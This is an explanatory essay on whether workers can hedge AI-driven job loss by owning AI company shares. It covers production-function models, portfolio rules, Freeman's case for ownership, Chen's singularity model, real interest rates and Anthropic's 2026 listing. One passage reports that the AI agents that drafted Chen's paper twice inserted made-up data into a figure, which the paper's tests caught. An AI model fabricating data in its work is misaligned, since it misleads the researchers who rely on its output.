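# Can owning AI company equity hedge individuals against losing their jobs to AI?

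## What shares would have to do to replace a wage

Most working-age adults live on what they earn, and AI may reduce or end those earnings. When a company replaces paid work with software, some of the money it spent on wages can become profit, which belongs to shareholders. Some economists, investors and forum writers therefore argue that workers should own shares in the companies whose AI may replace them, so that gains on the shares offset lost wages. The labour economist Richard Freeman made an early version of this argument about robots. Doubters answer that most workers have too little to invest, that they can't get the best stakes, that AI shares can fall while jobs are disappearing, and that governments may tax or seize the gains.

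A hedge is a holding that gains value when something else you depend on loses value. Fire insurance is close to an ideal hedge because it pays out when the house burns. A worker's largest asset is usually human capital, the present value of future earnings from work. The event to hedge is displacement, a lasting loss of job or pay because AI does the work. The proposed hedge is AI shares, listed shares whose value depends heavily on AI, such as those of AI developers, chip makers and cloud companies. Private stakes, meaning ownership of companies whose shares do not trade on an exchange, are harder for most workers to get.

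A payroll clerk who owns AI shares gets no automatic payout when the clerk's job is lost. The shares therefore carry basis risk, the risk that a hedge fails to move with the loss it should cover. The clerk's employer may buy its AI from a company whose shares the clerk doesn't own. Competition among AI developers may hold down their profits even as wages fall. Or the share price may have risen years earlier, when investors first expected the job losses, leaving little gain for anyone who buys late.

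Investors also face concentration risk, the risk of having much of their wealth depend on one company, industry or cause. Gioino (2026), in *AI’s entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers’ retirement plans*, describes an extreme case, in which a young AI company employee's salary, bonus, career and stock all depend on the same market story. That person could lose their job and savings together, and owning more AI shares would increase the risk instead of hedging it.

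### Labour's share and capital's share

Economists divide national income into a labour share, paid for work, and a capital share, paid to the owners of assets such as machines, land and companies. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, put labour's part at roughly 60% of value added in today's industrialised economies. A common way to model how the split might move is the constant-elasticity production function:

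Y = [aK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−a)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a is a weight between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily firms can swap machines for people. Under competition, each unit of capital earns what one more unit would add to output, which works out at a(Y/K)^(1/σ). Multiply by K, divide by Y, and the capital share is:

a(K/Y)^((σ−1)/σ)

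When capital grows faster than output, its owners collect income on more machines, but each machine earns less. If machines substitute poorly for people (σ below 1), the extra machines lack operators, so the return on each drops steeply and capital's share of income shrinks. If they substitute easily (σ above 1), the extra machines can take over work that people did, so the return drops slowly and capital's share grows. At σ = 1, the two effects cancel and the share stays the same. For example, if capital starts with 40% of income and the ratio of capital to output doubles, capital's share rises to about 57% when σ is 2 and falls to 20% when σ is 0.5.

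Workers need a hedge against falling pay, though, not against a falling labour share. In this equation, with a and σ fixed, more capital always raises wages, even when labour's share shrinks. For wages to fall, the technology has to change so that machines can do tasks that only people could do before.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models that change. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the work people can do. In the paper's business-as-usual simulation, output grows about 2% a year, and wages and the returns to capital rise roughly in tandem. In two AGI simulations, machines become able to do every task, over 20 years in one and over five in the other. On the 20-year path, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete. Afterwards people and machines are perfect substitutes, labour earns no more than capital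 does, and the economy grows 18% a year. In the remaining simulation, automation later slows, capital accumulates until labour is scarce again, and wages resume their growth.

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes a race between automation, which pulls wages down, and the build-up of capital that complements the remaining human tasks, which pushes them up. If automation is fast enough, wages can fall even if full automation never arrives. In the paper's AGI simulations, a stake in capital would pay off when wages fall, as the case for owning shares requires. But the simulations track capital as a whole, so they don't show how much of its return any particular set of listed companies would collect.

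The economists closest to the subject don't agree that labour's share of income will collapse. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, and Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, discussed it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2026. Both expect that machines will eventually produce some goods without human work anywhere in the supply chain. Trammell pointed out that this would be new, because capital still receives only about half the income across the whole supply chain for American computers and electronics. The effect on the overall split between capital and labour is ambiguous. If people quickly tire of the automated goods, the value of each additional one could fall faster than the quantity rises, and spending would shift to things people insist on getting from other people.

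Imas thinks this "relational sector" could be large. It would include doctors who leave their paperwork and phone calls to AI but still deliver diagnoses, because patients want to hear them from a person. In an experiment Imas described, buyers offered much more for a unique art print by a person than for one by AI, and the premium shrank when the print was one of 500. Trammell's central prediction is that the sector will be small, though Trammell added that it could go either way. In Trammell's example, people kept inventing new things to buy, and the share they spend on singers stayed negligible, although a Mongolian economist of the distant past might have expected them to get their fill of horses, yurts and yogurt and spend the rest of their money on singers.

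I find that analogy weaker than it first looks, because people made nearly all of those new things, so labour kept its share. It applies only once new goods arrive that need no human work, which nobody has observed yet. Imas complained that economists lack even basic data on how demand would respond.

Autor and Thompson found that across 303 American occupations between 1980 and 2018, pay tended to rise where automation removed the simpler tasks and fall where it removed the expert ones. Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both faced computerisation, but accounting clerks' wages rose 39% while their numbers fell 32%, and inventory clerks' wages fell 13% while their numbers rose 175%. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work in 2030, in jobs much like today's, but much less sure about 2040 and 2050. They consider one scenario in which labour loses its scarcity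 value and another in which new, unimagined kinds of work appear, and they recommend wider capital ownership as a hedge in either case.

### How many shares a worker should hold

Finance has a standard rule for investors who also have a job. With H for human capital and W for savings, the share of savings to put in stocks is:

α\*(1 + H/W) − β_H(H/W)

The first symbol, α\*, is the share that the same investor would hold in stocks if they had no earnings. It equals the expected return on stocks minus the return on a safe asset, divided by the product of the variance of stock returns and the investor's risk aversion. β_H measures how earnings move with stock returns. At a β_H of 0.2, a 10% fall in stocks comes with a lasting 2% fall in earnings on average. *Practical Finance* (Choi, Liu and Liu, 2025) credits the rule to Luis Viceira and John Campbell, and *A Mean-Variance Benchmark for Household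 Portfolios over the Life Cycle* (Munk, 2020) derives an equivalent one.

When β_H is zero, steady pay resembles a large holding of bonds, so the worker can put more of the savings into stocks. If β_H is positive, part of the worker's human capital already behaves like stock, and the rule subtracts that part from the stocks the worker should hold. If β_H is negative, pay tends to fall when stocks rise, and the worker should hold even more of them.

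Choi and colleagues consider a 55-year-old with $1 million in savings, human capital of about $925,000 and an α\* of 15.5%. The rule puts 30% of the savings in stocks if β_H is zero, about 2% if it is 0.3, and about 58% if it is −0.3.

Past estimates of β_H offer little support for either side. Choi and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.007 between the average American household's earnings growth and the returns of the S&P 500 from 1980 to 2020. They also cite an older study of 27 groups of workers, sorted by industry and education. The groups' earnings responded to the previous year's stock returns with coefficients between −0.18 and 0.32, most of them statistically indistinguishable from zero. Munk cites correlations between earnings and the shares of particular industries ranging from −0.4 to 0.1, so a narrow holding might hedge some workers better than the whole market would.

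None of this measures what happens to pay and AI shares when AI displaces people on a large scale. Advocates and doubters of the hedge disagree mostly about the sign of β_H. Advocates expect it to be negative, because the advance that raises AI profits also cuts pay. Doubters expect it to be near zero or positive, because a slump can take jobs and share prices down together.

### The size of the hedge

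Take a worker who earns $60,000 a year, has 20 years left to work and holds $50,000 of AI shares. At a real discount rate of 3%, the remaining pay is worth about $893,000 today. A lasting 30% pay cut would reduce that value by about $268,000.

| Loss of pay | Value of the loss | Gain needed on the $50,000 stake | Stake needed if the shares triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, starting now | $268,000 | 5.4 times the stake | $134,000 |
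| All of it, starting now | $893,000 | 17.9 times the stake | $446,000 |
| 30%, starting in ten years | $154,000 at that date | 3.1 times the stake | $77,000 |
| All of it, starting in ten years | $512,000 at that date | 10.2 times the stake | $256,000 |

A gain of 5.4 times the stake means the holding ends up worth 6.4 times its original value. If the loss of pay starts later, the shares have fewer years of pay to replace and longer to grow. Even so, covering a 30% pay cut that starts in ten years takes a real return of about 15% a year until then, and covering a total loss of pay takes about 27%. If the shares halve instead, the worker loses $25,000 on top of the lost pay.

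These figures leave out taxes, unemployment benefits and any pay rises the worker would have had. The total-loss case also assumes that the worker never earns again, but in the precedent Imas gave Patel, American telephone operators mostly found other jobs at lower pay when machines took over their work between 1920 and 1940. A partial hedge can still be useful. If the shares double, the $50,000 gain would replace ten months of wages after a job loss, or cover about a fifth of the cost of the 30% pay cut.

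This worker's human capital is nearly 18 times savings, so with the same α\* of 15.5% and a β_H of zero, the portfolio rule calls for stocks worth almost three times the worker's savings. A worker who can't borrow to invest would already be fully in stocks, so a negative β_H wouldn't change the holding, while a β_H above roughly 0.16 would reduce it to zero. For a worker with small savings, then, the case for hedging depends on which shares the worker holds. Munk's fuller version of the rule allows for this by adding a second portfolio, chosen for how each asset moves with the investor's earnings, to the ordinary one.

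### Who owns shares now

The worker in the example is better placed than most. The latest official figures come from the 2025 Survey of Consumer Finances, released on 9 October 2026 (Federal Reserve, 2026). 19% of American families own stocks directly, down from 21% in 2022, and their typical holding is $30,000 (Beren, 2026, *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly, 19.0% in 2025*). Including retirement accounts and mutual funds, 58% of families held some stock in the 2022 survey, but *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) puts the median holding in the bottom half at $12,600. A stake of that size would have to gain about 21 times its value to cover the example's 30% pay cut, and most such holdings are spread over far more than AI.

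The mismatch is worse for younger workers. Munk estimates that a typical American worker's human capital is about 55 times financial wealth at 25, and still more than 90% of total wealth at 45, so younger workers have to protect more future pay with less wealth. Baby boomers, many of them retired or close to it, hold 54% of US stocks, worth more than $25 trillion, by Gioino's figures, while Generation Z has $6 trillion in total wealth. The wealth gap between old and young has been widening. In the Fed's 2025 survey, families headed by someone aged 75 or older became the country's wealthiest, according to ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026), while the youngest families' wealth fell over three years.

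Workers at greater risk of large pay losses also seem to own less stock. In *Asymmetric Labor Income Risk*, Yeung compared American workers by industry and education between 2013 and 2022, and found that groups with a greater risk of steep falls in earnings kept a smaller share of their financial assets in directly held stocks.

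## The case for owning part of the machines

Richard Freeman made this argument in *Who owns the robots rules the world* (2014, updated 2015). He uses "robots" to mean any machinery, including AI programs, that can substitute for human work. Freeman asks readers to imagine a machine that can do their job and earn exactly what they earn. A worker who owned the machine would keep that income without having to work, and could add to it by taking a lower-paid job. If someone else owned the machine, the owner would collect the old wage and the worker would be looking for that lower-paid job with no other income.

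Freeman accepts the principle of comparative advantage, by which people keep the tasks where machines beat them by least, so he doesn't predict mass unemployment. In *Who Owns the Robots Rules the World* (Harvard Magazine, 2016), a version of his argument for general readers, he gives the example of a robot that is twice as good as a person at driving but only 50% better at picking blueberries. The robot drives and the person picks the berries, but the principle doesn't guarantee that berry-picking pays enough to live on. Freeman also pointed out that labour's share of national income fell between 1990 and 2009 in 26 of 30 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies.

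Unions could bargain for part of the gains, and governments could tax owners and pay workers. Freeman thought neither was likely, because unions had weakened across the rich world and ageing populations had left governments short of money. This political forecast may also apply to his own remedy, since spreading ownership needs governments to act too. But ownership may win public support more easily than taxes and transfers. *Ownership When AI/Robots Do More of the Work* (Freeman, 2018) cites polling in which most Americans looked favourably on employee ownership, and a Gallup poll in which 52% opposed a universal basic income for people who lose jobs to AI.

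### Ownership for every worker

Freeman lists several ways for workers to own capital: pension funds, mutual funds, shares they buy themselves and, his favourite, a stake in their own employer. He wanted governments to encourage employee ownership with tax breaks, and suggested they could favour employee-owned firms when awarding contracts. His policy was for all workers and didn't require anyone to guess which technology company would succeed.

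In an employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP, a trust typically borrows money to buy shares for the staff, and the company repays the loan from its cash flow. Jack Moriarty, who restated Freeman's case for American Compass, stresses that workers put in no savings of their own. That would help the many people who have little to invest, but Moriarty counts only about three million American workers with significant stakes in private ESOP companies. The plan has to buy back the shares when someone leaves, so a clerk who loses a job to software would get cash for the stake but none of the later profits from the software.

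Freeman's imaginary worker owned the machine that took the job, so the hedge was exact. An employee-owner instead holds part of one business and takes on concentration risk, since a rival with better AI could bankrupt the firm. Freeman cites an estimate that workers should keep no more than 10–15% of their assets in their own firm. He suspects this is too cautious because, in American surveys from 2002 to 2014, layoff rates averaged 2.3% for employee-owners and 9.9% for other workers. Those surveys cover ordinary business cycles, though, and may not predict layoffs well when software can do the work.

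By 2018 Freeman had concluded that employee ownership wasn't enough. He estimated that spreading share ownership and profit-sharing more widely might add about 5% to the median income, which wouldn't make up for falling wages. So he also wanted workers to own more of the whole economy, through pension funds and public investment funds.

Greenberg Gelbwaser, Kaplan and Lichtinger (2025), in *Addressing AI-Induced Labor Market Risks Through Enhanced Individual Capital Income*, apply similar reasoning to household savings. They want policy to raise the savings of people who own little. Where households already save a lot, they would allow early withdrawal of perhaps a third, but only once the government announces a long spell of high unemployment. This would help workers whose hedge is held in a pension, since someone who loses a job at 45 may otherwise be unable to withdraw the money.

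### The advice to individuals

Investment writer Ben Carlson argued in *The Biggest Risk & The Biggest Opportunity* (A Wealth of Common Sense, June 2025) that a worker's "best hedge" is to own stocks. If companies replace programmers, bookkeepers and customer-service staff with AI, he reasoned, their profit margins will rise. He meant stocks in the companies that benefit, which could include a supermarket that cuts its office staff as well as an AI developer. Carlson also expects AI to push prices down. Margins would then rise only if costs fell faster than prices, and competition may prevent that.

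Carlson warned in the same article that AI might be a bubble. He cited Michael Cembalest of JPMorgan, who estimated that the big technology companies would need $400–500 billion of new revenue to earn their usual margins on about $250 billion of yearly data-centre spending.

A short Effective Altruism Forum post, *How to hedge investment portfolio against AI risk?*, raises another concern: a fund tracking the S&P 500 would do badly if new AI firms suddenly outcompeted the old ones. Workers who buy a broad fund don't have to guess which companies will succeed, but the fund can't hold companies that haven't listed yet.

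The most ambitious version of the argument appeared in December 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and its risks. The writer argued that, by default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI. Talent is hard to buy today because the best people are hard to recognise, impossible to copy and often motivated by something other than pay. An AI that does research could be copied as many times as its owner could pay for the computers to run it, and it would work on whatever the owner wanted, so money would buy results much more directly.

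At the same time, people would lose the bargaining power their labor gives them. States have treated their citizens comparatively well since the industrial revolution partly because they needed skilled workers, and a state whose economy runs on AI has less reason to. Outsiders could no longer rise by founding a company or making a discovery, because AI would do both better. A basic income might keep everyone comfortable, but the writer doubted that governments would even out wealth, since large reductions in inequality have come through war, revolution, state collapse or plague. People would more or less keep the rank their capital gave them when AI took over the work.

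Many readers took this as a reason to pile up money. The writer later added a note explaining that the main point was the weakening position of people in general, and that "capital" included factories and data centres. The original essay granted that AI raises the stakes of personal finance over the next two to ten years, but the writer would be sad if anyone took a job in quantitative finance because of it. The essay gives workers looking for a hedge a reason to own capital, but very little guidance about which kind. One commenter noted that cash and a nuclear power station are both capital and would probably fare very differently. Others doubted that savings would matter at all after AGI.

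### Chen's model of the hedge

None of these writers estimated how much protection AI shares would give, but the model in Chen's *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) can be used to do so. In the model, a singularity is a sudden jump in AI productivity that shifts consumption from ordinary households to the owners of private AI companies. In the baseline case, total output and consumption rise 50% but the household's share halves, so the household consumes 75% of what it did before (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75).

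AI shares gain from the same event. They start with 15% of all dividends and capture a fifth of the rest, which gives them 32% of a total that has grown by half. Their dividends therefore rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while other shares' dividends rise to 1.2 times theirs. With a risk aversion of 4, the household values an extra dollar 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2, times as much once its consumption has fallen by a quarter. AI shares pay the most then, so the household bids up their price in advance. Chen measures this with the price-dividend ratio, a share's price divided by its yearly dividend.

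| Yearly chance of a singularity | AI shares | Other shares | AI ratio divided by other ratio | The same, if 20% of singularities cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.2% | 11.5 | 10.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 0.8% | 21.2 | 12.3 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 1.0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

At a yearly chance of 0.1%, the hedge barely affects prices, but at 1%, investors pay twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. Extinction risk shrinks this premium because the hedge can't help investors if they die.

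The worker in the earlier example has $50,000 in AI shares and would lose $268,000 from a 30% pay cut. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, Chen's equations imply that AI share prices would be about 2.4 times their old level after one. Prices would rise less than dividends because investors had already paid for some of the gain. The worker's shares would grow to about $120,000, and the $70,000 gain would cover roughly a quarter of the loss.

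Chen assumes rather than estimates the 3.2-fold rise in AI dividends. If AI companies' share of dividends didn't rise in a singularity, their stocks would hedge no better than any others. The market evidence is also weak. The technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, which fits the model but could also reflect faster growth in technology companies' earnings.

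The paper is also an experiment in automated research. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the preface and a short specification, and AI agents wrote the body and checked it against a set of tests. The tests twice caught made-up data in the opening figure. Proposition 3 holds that households unable to hedge may rationally block AI development. Chen says this is wrong as written, because the specification should have left extinction risk out of that part. The prices in the table don't depend on that proposition.

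Chen builds on a 2012 model by Nicolae Gârleanu, Leonid Kogan and Stavros Panageas, in which new companies displace older ones. As Chen describes it, investors in that model can't fully protect themselves because much of the wealth will go to innovators who haven't entered the economy yet. In Chen's version, the household can't buy private stakes, so listed AI shares are valuable as the best hedge available to it. If it could buy private stakes, it could hedge fully, and most of the premium on listed AI shares would disappear.

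### What the hedge costs

When other investors also want AI shares as insurance, they push up the price, so later buyers earn less. If the yearly chance of a singularity is 1%, Chen's figures imply that AI shares return about 5.8% in a year without one, against 9.7% for other shares. On $50,000, that is roughly $1,900 less a year. If a singularity came, the AI holding would be worth about $60,000 more than the same amount in other shares, but at a 1% chance, that payout is worth only about $600 a year on average.

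There would be an 82% chance of no singularity within twenty years, and in that case the AI holding would end up worth about half as much as the other holding. The average household in the model is just willing to accept this cost for the hedge. The hedge is therefore worth more than it costs to someone whose job is more exposed than average, and less than it costs to someone in a safer job.

Investors pay such a premium only if they expect displacement. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in *AGI and the EMH* (2023), argued that markets weren't expecting AGI at all. EMH stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect public information. Their evidence was the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, which a standard model gives as:

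r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the economy's growth rate. ρ measures how much people prefer consuming now, partly because they might die, and σ measures how much they want to keep consumption steady over time. People who expect to be much richer soon, or to die soon, have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them higher interest rates. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the real rate from 3% to 31%.

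The American 30-year real interest rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. Chow and colleagues' fuller model predicted 5.9% if AI that transforms the economy had roughly a 45% chance of arriving by 2043, and 2.8% if it had no chance.

Insurance might seem cheap to a worker who did expect AGI, but Chow and colleagues suggested betting against long-dated government bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. Higher rates also reduce what future dividends are worth today, so shares could fall as investors came to expect AGI, even if the technology turned out well. They discussed this problem in an appendix, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*.

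The forum post *No the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI* replied that nobody can expect to get rich from betting on early AGI, because the bet ties up money until the investor is either dead or so rich that the winnings hardly matter. It added that investors who believe in AGI would spend more, but no one person's spending moves interest rates. A commenter on the appendix noted that no fund pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%. These are good reasons to distrust interest rates as a forecast of AGI, but they are weaker objections to the hedge, because the worker fears being alive and out of work, when extra money would matter a great deal.

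Displacement also makes the interest-rate evidence harder to interpret. Chow and colleagues accept that if AGI enriched only a few people, everyone else might keep saving. They expect the effect to be modest, since the rich few would dominate the market and 30% growth would have to bring wide benefits. In Chen's model, however, fear of displacement makes households save more, which lowers rates. The safe real rate in the model is nearly 13% with no chance of a singularity and about 10.4% with a 1% yearly chance. Both rates are far too high, but the fall is plausible. Low real rates could therefore mean that investors don't expect AGI, or that they expect to lose from it.

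Long-term real interest rates have since risen considerably. Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) put the American 30-year real rate at around 3% in August, close to an 18-year high. Analysts pointed to heavy borrowing by AI companies and governments, solid growth and expected increases in central bank rates. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by then, double their total for 2025.

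By October the 10-year real rate was about 2.9%, compared with a peak of 4% in the dot-com boom, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). Strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI. They attributed about 70% of that share to expected productivity growth and about 25% to AI companies' borrowing.

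By ING's figures, hopes for AI-driven growth explain about 14% of the rise. The 30-year real rate has risen 1.4 percentage points since the end of 2022. If we generously assume that ING's split held for that whole period, those hopes added about 0.2 points. In Chow and colleagues' model, even a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2043 adds 0.5 points. Bond investors still don't seem to expect explosive growth, and a bet against bonds would have paid off mostly because of inflation and government deficits. The higher rates also reduce the value of AI shares, because much of the profit their buyers are paying for is years away.

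## Can workers buy AI shares, and do they rise when jobs are lost?

Until 2026, most workers couldn't buy shares in several of the companies that build the most advanced AI models. Anyone could buy shares in Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private. American rules mostly limit private share sales to accredited investors, such as people who earn over $200,000 a year or own more than $1 million besides their home. The worker earning $60,000 in the earlier example meets neither test. Rich outsiders had trouble too, because a private company can usually stop its employees and early investors from selling their shares.

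Ordinary investors could still get small indirect stakes. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Amazon and Alphabet have invested in Anthropic, and a few public funds hold some private AI shares among other assets. But someone who buys Amazon for its Anthropic stake mostly gets its retail, delivery and cloud businesses. SoftBank, a Japanese group that invested early in OpenAI, is a more direct bet. On 4 December 2026, its shares went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in one day, partly because of news that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets, according to Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

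### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after selling shares at $83 each. It expected up to 20% of the offering to go to individuals buying through brokers such as Charles Schwab and Fidelity. Most companies offer individuals 5–10%, according to ABC News' *What investors should know about Anthropic's unusual IPO* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026) puts the offering at $93.5 billion, so individuals could have received up to about $19 billion of shares, or 1.7% of the company.

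Vanguard, a large fund manager, found that most of its clients who pick their own investments did not take part in Anthropic's offering (Almazora, 2026, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*). Individual traders did put roughly $772 million into the shares on the first day, a record for a debut in data from the firm Vanda Research, but that was less than a tenth of 1% of the company's value.

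These shareholders have almost no say in what the company does. Anthropic gave its seven founders a special class of stock with 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust can elect or remove most of the board. The company also weighs shareholders' interests against "the long-term benefit of humanity", so it may pass up some profit. If Anthropic held back a product that would have replaced payroll clerks, the clerks might keep their jobs. But if a rival sold the same product, the clerks would lose their jobs and their Anthropic shares wouldn't make up for the lost wages.

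SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June, valued at $1.75 trillion (Tangermann, 2026, *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*). Its rocket business makes it a less direct bet on AI. OpenAI is still private. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*), but by December the company was preparing for a possible listing in 2027 (The Brussels Times, 2026, *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble*).

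### What index funds hold

Most workers who own stock own it through funds, often in a retirement account. An index fund buys shares of every company on a published list, usually with more money in the larger ones. Investors therefore get shares of a new company through the fund only after the company meets the rules for joining the list.

The Nasdaq-100 covers the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. New companies used to wait months to join, but now wait only 15 trading days, and Anthropic will join on 21 December, according to MarketWatch's *Anthropic is getting fast-tracked into the Nasdaq-100* (2026). The S&P 500, which more investors follow, requires at least 12 months of trading, so funds that track it can't buy Anthropic before late November 2027.

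Even then, a worker's stake through a fund would be small. The largest Nasdaq-100 fund, Invesco's QQQ, holds about $457 billion. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) reports estimates that QQQ would buy about $4.5 billion of Anthropic shares, or 1% of the fund. A worker with $50,000 in QQQ would own about $500 of Anthropic and gain about $1,000 if Anthropic's price tripled.

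Funds also have to pay the market price when a company joins the index. Anthropic closed at $121.04 on 3 December, 46% above the offer price. Fund buying doesn't guarantee a further rise, since SpaceX fell nearly 7% on the day it joined the index in July, according to AAP's *Anthropic nabs Nasdaq 100 spot after wild post-IPO ride* (2026).

### Buying at more than a trillion dollars

At $121.04 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.58 trillion. The worker with $50,000 of shares needs them to reach 6.4 times their value to cover a lasting 30% pay cut. If all the money were in Anthropic, the company would have to be worth about $10 trillion, or about six times as much as Meta, which MarketWatch valued at $1.63 trillion on 3 December.

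Private investors could buy much earlier. A stake bought when a company was worth $50 billion would have grown twentyfold by the time it was worth $1 trillion, or somewhat less if the company issued new shares. Anthropic would have to be worth about $32 trillion for a stake bought at $1.58 trillion to grow twentyfold.

A late buyer can still have a useful hedge. If Anthropic were worth $10 trillion, AI would probably be doing much of the work people are now paid for, and the worker might badly need the money. But today's price already reflects the displacement investors expect, and Anthropic's buyers are paying for profits that are still far off. The company reported a net loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026, although most of that came from accounting rules on its convertible debt and used no cash.

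### Four ways pay and AI shares could move

Being able to buy AI shares doesn't help a worker if the shares fall along with their pay. The hedge requires β_H to be negative, and whether it is depends on the scenario. The table below works through four scenarios for the $60,000 worker. The share-price changes are assumptions, chosen to show the direction and rough size of the effects. AI shares make up a third of the broad fund.

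| What happens | AI shares | Other shares | Value of lost pay | Result on $50,000 of AI shares | Result on $50,000 in a broad fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI displaces workers and listed AI companies profit | Triple | No change | $268,000 | +$100,000 | +$33,000 |
| AI displaces workers, but the gains go elsewhere | No change | Up 30% | $268,000 | $0 | +$10,000 |
| AI displaces workers, and their lost wages cut spending | Down 50% | Down 40% | $268,000 | −$25,000 | −$22,000 |
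| The AI boom ends and a downturn costs jobs | Down 60% | Down 20% | $60,000 | −$30,000 | −$17,000 |

AI shares help the worker only when listed AI companies keep a large part of what employers save on wages. Even then, the shares cover little more than a third of the loss in this example.

AI developers could miss out on the gains if they compete hard on price. Low prices would hurt this worker, because more employers would adopt AI while its developers earned less from each one. The broad fund rises in the table on the assumption that companies using AI, such as banks and supermarkets, keep the savings. If they passed the savings on to customers, or an unlisted developer captured them, neither holding would gain much.

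The research firm Citrini described a spending collapse in a scenario published in February 2026. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves their wages, but those workers then spend less at other companies. If enough companies do the same, sales fall across the economy and share prices fall too. Shares might rise at first because investors notice the savings before the lost sales, so a worker who sold early would do better than one who held on.

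Shares would collapse like this only if nobody else replaced the lost spending. The owners of AI companies would receive some of the money that used to go on wages, and might spend it or invest it in more data centres. Central banks could also cut interest rates, which tends to raise share prices. A small example came on 4 December, when the November jobs report was much weaker than economists expected. Traders reduced the number of quarter-point rate rises they expected in 2027 from three to two, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026), and more S&P 500 companies rose than fell that day. But a central bank fighting inflation has less room to cut rates, and investors still expected the Federal Reserve to raise them the following week.

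If the AI boom ends, the clerk may lose their job without being replaced by AI. Companies would stop building data centres, investors would feel poorer, and employers who have never used AI might cut staff in the downturn. In the table, this loss is one year out of work, which is smaller than the other losses but comes just as the clerk's savings have shrunk.

In Marginal Revolution's *A simple point about diversification* (May 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that people face AI risk in both their portfolios and their careers, and that the two will possibly "offset each other to some degree". Cowen also pointed out that a few AI and technology companies had driven much of the S&P 500's rise, so holding the index spreads risk less than it used to.

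Cowen suggested that investors might therefore demand a higher return for holding shares. Chen's model implies that they would accept a lower return on AI shares, because in the model those shares gain when households lose out. If AI shares instead add to the risk people already carry at work, investors should want a higher return, as Cowen suggested. Cowen also described a "stupid" way to hedge in the other direction, which is to buy lots of Nvidia and plan a consulting career that doesn't involve AI in case the shares fail.

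### The autumn 2026 sell-off

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. From 6 October to 20 November, the chip maker Nvidia fell 47.5%, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). Anthropic's shares reached $115.10 on their first day, then fell 34% in four trading sessions, to $75.61 at one point on 24 November. They closed that day at $81.91, below their offer price (Faridi, 2026, *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark*). By 3 December they had risen 48% from that close.

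Employment hardly changed over the same period. American employers added 144,000 jobs in October and cut 6,000 in November. Unemployment fell to 4%, its lowest since January 2025, although an economist at ING attributed this more to people leaving the workforce than to new jobs. AI shares lost much of their value without mass job losses or, so far, a recession.

This is weak evidence about β_H. If β_H were 0.3, the fall in the S&P 500 would come with a lasting 3.5% pay cut, and if it were −0.3, with a lasting 3.5% raise. We can't tell which is closer to the truth from two monthly job counts, particularly because the margin of error on one month's change is more than 100,000 jobs. Employers also take months to react to a fall in share prices, so any layoffs could still be coming.

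Some of the reasons for the sell-off were specific to Nvidia. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November over a scandal and later returned, and regulators were reported to be investigating its accounts. None of this affects how safe a payroll clerk's job is. A worker who held Nvidia as a hedge therefore lost money on events unrelated to the risk being hedged, which is an example of basis risk.

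Investors also doubted that AI would earn enough to justify what companies were spending on chips and data centres. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target. Weak revenue could be good or bad for workers. If employers are buying less AI because it can't do the work, jobs are safer than people thought, and workers who bought AI shares lose money on a hedge they turned out not to need. If employers have switched to cheaper AI, jobs may be disappearing just as fast while the shares fall.

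The hedge looks better over a longer period. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US reported in November 2026 that there were 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Nvidia was worth roughly $700 billion in April 2023. Bomey's figures imply that it was worth around $2.8 trillion after the sell-off, about four times as much. An office worker who bought Nvidia shares in 2023 and later lost their job would have had a large gain to live on.

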